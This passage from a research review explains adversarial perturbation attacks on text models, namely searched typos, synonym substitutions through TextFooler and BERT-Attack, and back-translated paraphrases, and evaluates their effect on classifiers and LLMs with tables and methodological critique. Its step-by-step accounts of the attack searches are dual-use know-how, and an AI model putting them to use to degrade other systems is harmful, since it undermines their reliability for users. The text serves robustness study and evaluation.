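The attacker starts with "ruined" and tries inserting a letter ("ruinned"), deleting one ("ruied"), swapping two ("riuned") and replacing one ("ruimed"), then keeps the edit that most lowers the probability of the negative label. If the label is still negative, the attacker moves on to "ending". The search stops when the label changes or the attacker reaches the edit limit.

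Ranking greatly reduces the number of misspellings to try. If each word of a 50-word review has 20 possible typos, there are about half a million ways to misspell two of the words, but scoring every word takes only 51 calls to the classifier. However, the ranking can miss words that matter together. If a review calls a film "dull and tedious", the classifier can still label it negative after either adjective is deleted, because the other remains, so neither scores highly.

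On eight datasets, DeepWordBug cut accuracy by an average of 68% for a classifier that took whole words as input and 48% for one that took single characters. The word-based classifier probably lost more because a fixed vocabulary of whole words can't represent most misspellings. *TextBugger* reports successful attacks on commercial text-analysis services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, including some with texts prepared against other models. When Zhu and colleagues used the two methods to alter the instructions given to language models, the average performance drop rate (PDR) was 0.21 for TextBugger and 0.17 for DeepWordBug.

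Papers disagree about how innocent these edits look. According to *ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a rival method, TextBugger altered more than 59% of the words on average, and nearly 98% of the web addresses in a set of Twitter messages. A misspelt address no longer leads to the same page, even if a reader can guess what the sender meant. Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, also warns that enough misspellings can change a text's meaning irreversibly. In a user study reported in *TextBugger*, however, the edits had little effect on human understanding. The edits could be both heavy and understandable, since people can often read badly misspelt text, but a message with typos in most of its words would not look ordinary.

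### Typos in reasoning problems

When a problem takes several steps, one misread word can make the later steps wrong. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about a novelist called Regina, in which "year" became "yar" and "has" became "haas". The model got the name wrong in its first step and reversed the relation between this year's novels and last year's in its second.

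The white-box search uses the model's gradients to find the most influential words in a question. It makes a batch of versions, each with one random typo in those words, and keeps the version most likely to draw the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." It then repeats the process to add the next typo. Each typo is a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. The search may not find the most harmful typos because it selects for that one reply and not directly for wrong answers.

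The table shows accuracy (%) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Gan and colleagues ran the search directly on the first two models and tested the other three with the typos they had found on Mistral-7B.

| Model | No typos | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 68.5 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
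| ChatGPT | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 81 |

Scores fall steadily as typos are added, with no sign of a threshold below which typos are harmless. Mistral-7B lost about five points after the first edit and an average of about three points per edit over all eight, leaving it with less than half its original score. GPT-4 lost only seven points in total. Gan and colleagues attribute this to human-like comprehension, but they never searched for typos against GPT-4 itself, so some of its resilience may only be because typos chosen for a small model work less well on other models. They also tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on just 100 problems per dataset.

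Typos placed at random did far less harm than searched ones:

| Model | No typos | Random typos | Four searched typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 39.2 | 27.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 40.3 | 29.8 |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 37.4 | 26.4 |

Random typos made no difference beyond chance for two of the three models. The right-hand column overstates the effect of careless typing by ten points or more. The searched typos for Vicuna-33B again came from Mistral-7B.

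Some of the edits found by search also changed the question's meaning. One of Gan and colleagues' examples asks which of four things an objective should not be: broad, achievable, measurable or time-bound. The intended answer is "broad". Deleting one letter turns "time-bound" into "Tie-bound", which is arguably also something an objective should not be. In another example, "each stick of jerky" becomes "each stick of jer kg", which looks like a unit of weight. A model that gets these wrong may be answering the question as edited.

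An ordinary spelling checker would flag many of the typos Gan and colleagues use, such as "szfe", "beec" and "shoulld", although they describe their errors as ones that checkers don't catch. The typos most likely to get past a checker are those that produce another real word, like "Tie-bound", and these are also the most likely to change the meaning.

A gentler test found a loss between those two extremes. For *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) had a language model scramble or replace letters in arithmetic questions, such as turning "times" into "tmies", without searching for the most harmful version. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average accuracy over six datasets fell from 84.3% to 77.5%. A method that corrects the question before answering it raised the average to 82.2%. The largest fall was from 74.0% to 57.9% on AQUA, a set of algebra problems. On the other five datasets, accuracy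 fell by between 3.5 and 6.7 points.

### What ordinary typing errors do

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built MulTypo, a typo generator that imitates how people mistype. It replaces a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard for the text's language, and swaps two adjacent letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. It puts more errors in longer words and leaves numbers unchanged. Volunteers and paid raters judged an average of 10 out of 15 English sentences with these typos to be natural, against about 5 out of 15 with typos that ignored the keyboard. Arabic was the only one of the twelve languages in which MulTypo's typos were not judged more natural.

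They then tested 18 open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, putting typos in the queries but not in the instructions. The typo rate is the number of typos divided by the number of words, so a rate of 10% puts about four typos into a 37-word maths problem. At that rate, the Qwen models' accuracy on reading comprehension fell from just over 50% to around 45%, while their scores for judging whether one sentence implies another barely changed. Their accuracy on grade-school maths fell from about 40% with clean text to 27% at a typo rate of 70%, far higher than any normal user would produce.

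Realistic typos were usually milder than the alternatives. For one model, Gemma 3 4B, Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared MulTypo with typos that ignored the keyboard and with real edits from Wikipedia's revision history. MulTypo left the highest score in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and typo rate. The gap was widest in mathematics:

| Typo rate | Ignoring the keyboard | Wikipedia edits | MulTypo |
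|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

They suggest that models cope better with human errors because training data contains similar ones. That is plausible, but the low scores for genuine Wikipedia edits at high rates don't fit it well. Some of those edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, so not all of them are typos. Protecting the numbers may also have helped MulTypo's maths scores.

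Larger models weren't reliably more robust to typos. At a 10% typo rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%, but in the Qwen family the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%, and the one in between lost 8.2%. Adding more demonstrations to the prompt didn't narrow the gap in scores between clean and misspelt queries.

The language made more difference. The next table shows the percentage of the score lost at a 10% typo rate, averaged over tasks.

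| Model family | English | German | Russian | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −2.0 | 1.5 | 11.9 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| OLMo | 3.0 | 6.4 | 15.8 | 8.6 | 5.9 |

The negative figure means Gemma's English score rose slightly. Typos did the least harm in English for Gemma and OLMo, but not for Qwen. Some datasets lack some languages, so the columns don't cover exactly the same tasks. Even so, losses of 10% or more in Hindi, Bengali and Russian suggest that testing only in English understates how much typos hurt performance for many users.

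### Misspelt messages to medical models

Roughly 14% of health-related searches contain a typo, according to one related study cited in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). A patient writing to a medical chatbot may be ill, in a hurry or using a second language.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered 208 patient cases taken from a set of cancer patients' questions written by GPT-4 and from a medical forum on Reddit. For typos, they inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, or about one error every five or six words. In a separate version, they inserted one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions. Four models, including GPT-4 and a specialised medical model, then gave advice on the cases. One of the four, Llama-3-8B, also classified all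 the replies by, among other things, whether they told the patient to manage the problem at home.

A model can give different advice when asked the same thing twice, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the changes they saw when they repeated the original message. The figures are the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

| Change in advice | Typos | Extra spaces |
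|---|---|---|
| Any change | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Towards managing at home | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Towards managing at home, wrongly | 1.8 | 3.1 |

Typos made the advice less consistent but did not clearly push it in one direction, since the 1.0 is indistinguishable from zero. Stray spaces, which leave every letter in place, shifted the advice towards recommending less care. The last row covers only cases with a clinician's verdict, so it can exceed the row above it.

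In a second experiment, on diagnosis, typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on whether the model received a written case, a conversation or a summary. Extra spaces lowered it by 6.7 to 9.1 points, putting the whole text in lower case by 6.3 to 7.7, and changing full stops to exclamation marks by 5.2 to 7.6. Such different edits are unlikely to be almost equally harmful, so something else that the altered runs had in common may account for part of the loss.

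Joshi and colleagues got more reassuring results when they tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical language model. The tasks were classifying sentiment, identifying conditions from medical abstracts and answering questions about patients' notes. They introduced typos, replaced words with similar-sounding ones, or deleted words. In 151 of 270 comparisons the score changed by less than 5% of its original value, and in 15 it fell by more than half. Typos did less harm than deleted words.

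The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Joshi and colleagues compared total scores, which stay the same if typos fix as many answers as they break. Gourabathina and colleagues counted the individual recommendations that changed. In their first experiment, overall accuracy held steady while the advice to particular patients changed.

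## How does replacing words with synonyms mislead a model?

A synonym swap replaces one correctly spelt word with another. The attacker can rank the words by importance, as with typos, but no mechanical rule produces synonyms the way deleting a letter produces a misspelling. Attacks usually take replacements from a thesaurus, a numerical map of word meanings, or a language model that predicts which words would fit. All three sources can supply words that change the meaning of the text, in which case the attacked model may be right to change its answer.

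### Where the replacements come from

WordNet is a hand-built database that groups English words by sense. An attack called PWWS, described in *Semantic Stealth* (2024), tries every WordNet synonym for each word in a text and picks the one that shifts the classifier's prediction most. A word with several senses has a different set of synonyms for each, and a plain lookup doesn't show which sense the sentence uses. *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (Rawal and Toneva, 2023) gives the example "This game is a killer, totally blew my mind", with "killer" replaced by "slayer". The two words are synonyms only in the literal sense, so the replacement loses the slang compliment. Other swaps change the meaning less. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) replaces 10% of the words in each part of a prompt with WordNet synonyms, turning "a sentiment classification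 agent" into "a sentiment analysis agent".

The second source is word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from the words around it in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. But opposites also occur in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" have the same frame. As a result, "hot" and "cold" get similar vectors.

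Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, adjusted existing vectors to reduce this problem. They took about 12,800 pairs of antonyms and 31,800 pairs of synonyms from reference databases and minimised

$$\sum_{(u,w)\in A}\max(0,\,1-d'_{uw})\;+\sum_{(u,w)\in S} d'_{uw}\;+\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\max(0,\,d'_{ij}-d_{ij})$$

Here *d* is the distance between two words before the adjustment (1 minus the cosine) and *d*′ is the distance afterwards. The first sum pushes the antonym pairs in *A* apart until they are at right angles, and the second pulls the synonym pairs in *S* together. The third penalises moving a word away from its old neighbours *N*(*i*), which keeps most of what the original vectors captured. The nearest neighbours of "expensive" changed as follows:

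| Vectors | Nearest words to "expensive" |
|---|---|
| Original | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive |
| Adjusted | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |

The adjustment removes the antonyms, but "afford" is a verb and "overpriced" adds a complaint. Each word also still has only one vector, whatever the sentence, so the vector can't separate the senses of an ambiguous word.

The third source is a masked language model, such as Google's BERT, which learned by filling in blanks in text. It uses the rest of the sentence, so its suggestions tend to be grammatical and suit the context. But a word can fit the blank and still change the sentence's meaning. If "good" is missing from "The food was good", "bad" fits just as well.

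### One instruction through TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, which uses the adjusted vectors and filters the candidates twice. Zhu and colleagues used it to produce their "calculate the address" instruction. The original began "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem", and TextFooler replaced "answer" with "address" and "instructor" with "prof". The candidates and scores below are invented to show how a search could reach that result.

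Suppose a model given the original instruction solves 80% of a set of problems, and the searcher wants to bring that below 50%. TextFooler first ranks the instruction's words by importance, leaving out function words such as "the". "Answer" ranks highest, followed by "instructor".

For "answer", it then collects up to 50 of the nearest words in the vector space, discarding any whose cosine with the original is below a threshold. Jin and colleagues set this threshold at 0.7, while Zhu and colleagues lowered it to 0.6, which lets in more distant words. One filter then removes candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word. A second removes any that make the new sentence's vector too different from the original sentence's. Zhu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.84.

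| Candidate for "answer" | Part of speech | Sentence similarity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| solution | noun | 0.97 | 81 |
| reply | noun | 0.93 | 74 |
| address | noun | 0.88 | 58 |
| retort | noun | 0.81 | rejected |
| respond | verb | rejected | rejected |

"Address" is close in meaning to "answer" only as a verb, as in addressing a question. It still passes the first filter because it can also be a noun, and it passes the second because the rest of the sentence is unchanged. No candidate has brought accuracy below 50%, so TextFooler keeps the most harmful one, "address", and moves on to "instructor".

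With "address" in place, suppose "teacher" gives 57%, "prof" 48% and "trainer" 45%. Both "prof" and "trainer" meet the goal, so TextFooler picks whichever keeps the sentence closer to the original, even if the other lowers the percentage more. If that is "prof", the search ends with the instruction that Zhu and colleagues reported.

The filters remove some very poor candidates. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective", but it chose "diction" when the sentence filter was removed. Jin and colleagues also list errors that the filters missed. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other", which is wrong in both meaning and grammar. In another sentence, "biking" became "motorcycle", because "biking" can be a noun. They note that the sentence filter is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts shorter than about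 20 words. Many instructions are that short, so the filter may be least reliable on the texts that Zhu and colleagues applied it to.

The choice of which words to replace makes a large difference to accuracy. On short film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy was still 68.3%. The random version still used the most harmful synonym for each word, so an ordinary writer's synonyms would probably reduce accuracy less.

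### How BERT-Attack differs

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the overall procedure but uses BERT to propose the words. It ranks words by replacing each one with a blank instead of deleting it. It then gives BERT the whole sentence, with no blanks, and takes the most probable words at each position as candidate replacements.

Leaving the original word in place keeps BERT's suggestions closer to it. If "cat" is blanked out of "I like the cat", the remaining words fit "dog" just as well, but if "cat" stays in the input, the suggestions are more likely to be related to it. Leaving the words in place also lets BERT produce candidates for all of them in one pass over the sentence. A similar attack, *BAE* (2020), blanks out the word instead.

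BERT splits rare words into several pieces, so the attack has to combine suggestions for each piece. Ten suggestions for each of three pieces would give 1,000 combinations, which the attack ranks by how likely they are according to BERT's predictions. It then tries the candidates on the target model and stops at the first that changes the label, whereas TextFooler looks for the one closest in meaning.

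The method has no part-of-speech filter, because Li and colleagues rely on BERT to produce grammatical text. For sentiment tasks they remove antonyms with a dictionary, since BERT doesn't distinguish them from synonyms, but they concede that antonyms and unrelated words can still get through. One of their successful attacks changed "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it", which made the model classify a positive review as negative. "Inordinately" means excessively, so the new sentence is at least odd as praise. Another attack replaced "some" with "many", which is grammatical in the same position but means a different quantity.

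BERT-Attack changed one word in the maths instruction, replacing "answer" with "sum". "Calculate the sum" is fluent English and would be correct for an addition problem, but a model given a division problem could read it as asking for addition.

The next table compares the two attacks on BERT classifiers. Each cell shows the classifier's accuracy after the attack, with the share of words the attack changed in brackets.

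| Text (average words) | Original accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (215) | 90.9 | 13.6 (6.1%) | 11.4 (4.4%) |
| Yelp reviews (157) | 95.6 | 6.6 (12.8%) | 5.1 (4.1%) |
| AG News items (43) | 94.2 | 12.5 (22.0%) | 10.6 (15.4%) |
| SNLI statements (8) | 89.4 | 4.0 (18.5%) | 7.4 (12.4%) |

BERT-Attack changed fewer words than TextFooler on every dataset and did more damage on all of them except SNLI, which asks whether a short statement follows from a description. Li and colleagues think contextual replacement works less well on very short texts because they give BERT little context. BERT-Attack also needed fewer calls to the target model, with 454 per IMDB review against TextFooler's 1,134. All these results are for small models fine-tuned for one task, and the attacks ran a separate search for every text, so the results don't show how a large language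 model would respond to one altered instruction. The changes also weren't always small. TextFooler replaced about nine of the 43 words in an average news item.

### Why a spelling checker misses it

A spelling checker would miss a swap between "sum" and "address" because both words are in its dictionary. Zhu and colleagues note that grammar tools can detect character-level edits, but detecting word-level attacks requires understanding meaning. A grammar checker might flag "One man testify" but not "calculate the address", which is grammatical. A language model could flag that phrase as unlikely, but this would work less well against BERT-Attack, which picks words that are likely in context.

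Synonym substitutions are also harder to correct than typos. A reader can tell which word "answre" was meant to be, but can't tell from "calculate the sum" that a word was replaced.

### Swaps that leave a model's output alone

Rawal and Toneva used the same kind of search for the opposite purpose. They looked for edits that a model ignores and then tested whether a second model ignored them too. For a text *x* and a reference model *m*₁, the search looks for the altered text that changes the model's output probabilities least:

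$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}\neq x}\; \lVert m_1(x)-m_1(\tilde{x})\rVert_1$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. The allowed edits were WordNet synonyms for synonym invariance and swaps of letters inside a word, such as "loud" to "luod", for typo invariance. Neither version changed function words or words of fewer than four letters.

They then gave *x* and *x*′ to a second model. Their first measure, Hard-SCoPE, is the share of texts for which the second model's label stays the same. The second, Soft-SCoPE, also accounts for whether the two models' probabilities change by similar amounts. Suppose the edit lowers the reference model's probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.89. A second model whose probability falls from 0.80 to 0.79 scores higher on Soft-SCoPE than one whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60, though both labels stay "positive".

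Rawal and Toneva compared BERT with DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate it. The two had similar accuracy on film reviews (93% and 89.5%). Most of the synonym swaps that didn't affect BERT didn't affect DistilBERT either, but this was true of noticeably fewer of the typos. Rawal and Toneva suggest that filling in blanks teaches a model that different words can fit the same context, while the books and Wikipedia articles used in training contain few misspellings. They didn't test that explanation.

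Among five sizes of BERT, the larger models generally ignored the edits that smaller ones ignored, but the smaller models less often ignored the edits that larger ones ignored. The pattern was similar when OpenAI's InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, were tested on word swaps that GPT-2 ignored. Two of them, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001, had the same accuracy of 94%, but the larger one, text-davinci-001, ignored more of these swaps. This test used only 100 sentences.

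A high Hard-SCoPE score doesn't show that two models ignore edits for the same reason. A model that labelled every review "positive" would score 100% with any reference model, and a model whose predictions rarely changed would also score highly. The larger models' scores may therefore reflect only greater stability. The study also provides little evidence about attacks, because it selected edits that were harmless to at least one model.

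### Synonyms in tests of current models

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on questions that Llama-3.3-70B had rewritten with synonyms. Llama replaced words throughout the questions and answer options, without targeting any model's weaknesses. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5-mini fell from 80.0% to 70.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 84.9% to 76.1%. Changing the sentence structure while keeping the words lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

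Part of the loss probably comes from poor synonyms. One question asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", is the established name of Maslow's theory, but the rewriting model changed it to "Ladder of necessities", even though Kostić and colleagues had told it to preserve specialist terms.

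The ranking of the 23 models on MMLU hardly changed, and most of the stronger ones lost between 8 and 10 points. Damaged questions would tend to produce this pattern, since every model got the same ones, but a weakness shared by all the models could too. On SQuAD, where models find an answer in a passage, the rewriting had to leave the words of the answer intact. Models lost an average of 3.4 points there on a score that measures overlap with the correct answer. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the smaller loss is consistent with altered key terms causing some of the harm on MMLU.

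More careful synonyms seem to do less damage. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) replaced medical terms using BioSyn, a tool that matches different names for the same medical concept, and found that medical models generally tolerated simple changes of wording. Changing the vocabulary of prompts can even help, and *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports a median gain of 1.26% from doing so. The attack on "calculate the answer" changed one word in an instruction to older models, but none of these three studies isolates the effect of such a change on a current model.

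### Which words go with stable answers?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for wording that makes a prompt less sensitive to change. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Two variants reworded and restructured the instruction, two added irrelevant background, two changed the style, two made the wording vaguer, and two added typos and messy formatting. Qwen-plus then answered all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

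For each instruction, Xie and colleagues calculated the mean and the standard deviation of its eleven scores. Instructions with higher means had less variable scores, and the line of best fit was

$$\text{mean score} = 93.60 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation}$$

The standard deviation accounted for 70% of the variation in the means. This is an association, although Xie and colleagues call it a scaling law. Some of it follows from arithmetic, because one low score both lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. If all eleven variants score 90, the standard deviation is zero. If one drops to 40, the mean falls to about 85 and the standard deviation rises to about 14. Scores also can't exceed 100, so an instruction with a mean of 98 has little room to vary. Task difficulty could affect both figures too, since a model may answer an easy question well however it is worded.

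To find words associated with stability, they picked out the 3,247 instructions with an above-median mean and a below-median standard deviation, then looked for words and short phrases that were more common in this group than in the other 8,753. Two kinds stood out, technical vocabulary (such as "algorithm", "protocol" and "specification") and explicit directions (such as "compare and contrast" and "step-by-step explanation"). However, the heading of the chart showing these words describes the group as highly sensitive, while the caption describes it as highly robust, so it isn't certain which group the words came from. Even if the caption is right, "algorithm" may be common in the stable group because programming questions have more clear-cut answers, not because the word steadies the model.

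An experiment gives better evidence of cause. Xie and colleagues had a program rewrite prompts to include technical terms and explicit directions, then compared the old and new versions on six kinds of task. These are the scores from the automated judge for three of them:

| Task | Mean, before → after | Standard deviation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
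| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |
| Health | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |

Scores varied less on all six tasks, so the rewriting as a whole probably made answers more consistent. But it didn't always make them better. If less variation were enough to raise the mean at the rate in the formula, the mean score for creative writing should have risen by about five points, but it fell by six.

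The experiment also doesn't show that particular words caused the effect, because the rewritten prompts asked for more specific things. In one example, a request for a Python function to sort a list was rewritten to name the QuickSort method. Specifying the method would make the answers more alike even if the model were no less sensitive to wording.

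## What happens when a prompt is back-translated or paraphrased?

Back-translation puts a text into another language and then back into the original one. It is an automatic way to paraphrase, and unlike a synonym swap it can change a whole sentence at once, grammar included. Here is an invented instruction before and after a round trip through Chinese:

> Before: Read the review and give only the label that fits the whole text.
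>
> After: Please read the comment and only give a label suitable for the full text.

"Review" became "comment" because one Chinese word covers both, and "only" moved in front of the verb. Chinese has no articles, so the translator had to guess one when translating back into English and turned "the label" into "a label". This changes the instruction slightly, because "the label that fits" implies that exactly one does. The difference hardly matters with two opposite labels, but it might matter for a news story that fits both "business" and "technology".

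How much back-translation changes a prompt depends on the intermediate language. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) compared Spanish medical questions with their back-translations. On a measure of shared character sequences, where identical texts score 100, the questions scored 88 after going through Italian, 83 through English and 71 through Kazakh. A measure based on word vectors fell much less, from 0.96 for Italian to 0.90 for Kazakh. The paper interprets this as 90–96% of the meaning surviving, but a similarity score isn't a percentage of meaning, since losing the word "not" might barely lower it.

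A language model can also do both translations. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), a test of models that turn text into vectors, calls a language model twice and picks the intermediate language at random.

### From paraphrase rules to translated instructions

Researchers used translation to attack text models well before anyone applied it to prompts. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin generated paraphrases with translation models and looked for ones that changed a model's prediction. They generalised these into simple rules, such as replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun. Because a rule applies to many texts, it can expose a general weakness rather than an isolated failure. In the same year, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues trained a neural network on back-translated sentences to rewrite a text in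 a requested grammatical structure, in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*.

For the "semantic-level" part of *PromptRobust*, Zhu and colleagues used translation to imitate how people from different countries might write an instruction. Starting from an English prompt, GPT-4 wrote ten prompts per dataset in each of six languages (Chinese, French, Arabic, Spanish, Japanese and Korean). The researchers then used Google Translate to translate the 60 prompts for each dataset into English.

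This gave GPT-4 more freedom than a plain round trip would. In the one example that Zhu and colleagues print, "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem related to", followed by a blank for the topic, became "Compute the result of" and the same blank. The new version drops the role of instructor. If the blank still holds the topic, an algebra problem would come with the instruction "Compute the result of algebra", which doesn't make sense. The missing words could cause any harm from such a prompt as easily as the translated style could.

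The typo and synonym attacks search for the worst wording, whereas GPT-4 and Google Translate produced these prompts without any feedback from the model under test. The sixty prompts could still include a very bad one, but only by chance. Even so, the average performance drop rate was 0.22, about the same as for the typos TextBugger found by searching.

### Hundreds of wordings for each task

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested far more wordings. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty versions by hand, which left an average of 240 per task for simple word puzzles and 175 for harder reasoning tasks. They then ran up to 16 open models on 100 queries with each version, collecting over 6.5 million answers. The study also included 14 tasks with paraphrases written by people and a small test of four OpenAI models,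 for a total of 39 tasks and 20 models.

Benchmarks usually compare models using a single instruction per task, so Mizrahi and colleagues tested whether the models would rank in the same order with different instructions. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and, with this many rankings, close to 0 if they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the word puzzles and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the reasoning tasks. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp came first with one instruction and ninth with another.

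They also report that 15 of the 25 tasks had a pair of instructions that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This is less surprising given that 240 instructions form 28,680 pairs and they looked for the most extreme one. Kendall's W is a better summary because it uses every instruction. Faulty paraphrases don't seem to explain the results, since leaving them in hardly changed how the models ranked by average or best performance.

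Some of the largest effects came from changing one word:

| Model | Change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | Write a word that "excludes" → "lacks" the letter | 19 → 81 |
| Flan-T5-large | The same change | 54 → 12 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Create a "word" → "term" that excludes the letter | 81 → 42 |
| text-davinci-002 | What is "the" → "a" word that rhymes with the query | 3 → 78 |

In the first two rows, the same edit helps one model and harms a smaller one from the same family. Mizrahi and colleagues picked these cases because they were dramatic. The accuracies for the letter puzzle all match counts out of 26, so each is apparently based on one query per letter of the alphabet. Still, a change from 5 correct answers to 21 is too large to be explained by chance alone.

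The last row involves an article, a kind of word that back-translation often changes. The question offered two words, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 3% suggests that text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, was not just choosing the wrong word. It may have offered a rhyme of its own or replied in a form that the scoring program rejected.

A model's best score can also be much higher than its average. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B had the highest scores of all 16 models (74%) when tested with each model's best instruction, but they averaged 17% and 15% over all the instructions. A developer who can test hundreds of versions might reasonably choose either model, but someone who writes a single instruction would probably get poor results from both.

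### Why the worst wording is hard to predict

Cao and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B-chat on eleven wordings of each query. When they counted only the worst wording for each query, the model scored 9.38%, which was 45.48 points below its best score.

The size of the gap depends on how many wordings they tried:

| Wordings per query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst (%) | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
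| Best (%) | 29.2 | 37.3 | 42.0 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 54.9 |

Cao and colleagues say that the scores level off, and the scores do change more slowly towards the right of the table. But the eleventh wording still widened the gap by 1.3 points, so the gap of 45.48 points is specific to eleven wordings and would be larger with twenty.

If some wordings were simply bad, different models should do worst on the same ones. Cao and colleagues tested this by ranking the eleven wordings of each query by how well each model did, then calculating Kendall's W across models. They describe the agreement within model families as moderate. However, when only a few rankings are compared, W is well above zero even if they are unrelated. Its expected value for *k* unrelated rankings is 1/*k*, and the average correlation between pairs of rankings is

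$$\bar{r} = \frac{kW-1}{k-1}$$

Applying this to their figures gives much weaker agreement:

| Models | *k* | W | W expected by chance | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 3 | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 1.1 (2B, 7B) | 2 | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral, 7B each | 3 | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 |
| All seven models | 7 | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |

Even models from the same family barely agree on which wordings are good. The three Llama models shared a worst wording on 2% of queries, compared with about 0.8% expected by chance. The two Gemma models shared one on 13%, compared with 9% by chance. This low agreement supports Cao and colleagues' conclusion that the worst wording can't be recognised without reference to a model, and does so more strongly than their own reading of the numbers. But random variation in the answers or in GPT-4 Turbo's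 judgements would also lower the agreement, and would make the gap between the best and worst wordings look larger than it is.

Access to the model didn't do much to help predict which wording would work better. Cao and colleagues first tried perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. In about 45% of cases it had little or no correlation with performance, and in the rest the correlation was positive about as often as negative. Next they trained a small network to pick the better of two wordings from the model's internal activations, but its accuracy was close to chance. Finally they asked the models to pick. Llama-2-70B-chat chose the better wording 53% of the time, rising to 59% when the choice was between the best and the worst.

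Someone looking for a harmful paraphrase therefore has little choice but to try many on the target model and score the answers. A user who wants to avoid a bad wording has the same problem, and usually has no correct answer to check against.

A wording can also work well for one example and badly for another. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models and found that the same template was rarely the best or worst on every example. This interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples, and for over 70% on some tasks. Switching to a template that does better on average would therefore leave much of this variability.

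### Paraphrase tests since 2025

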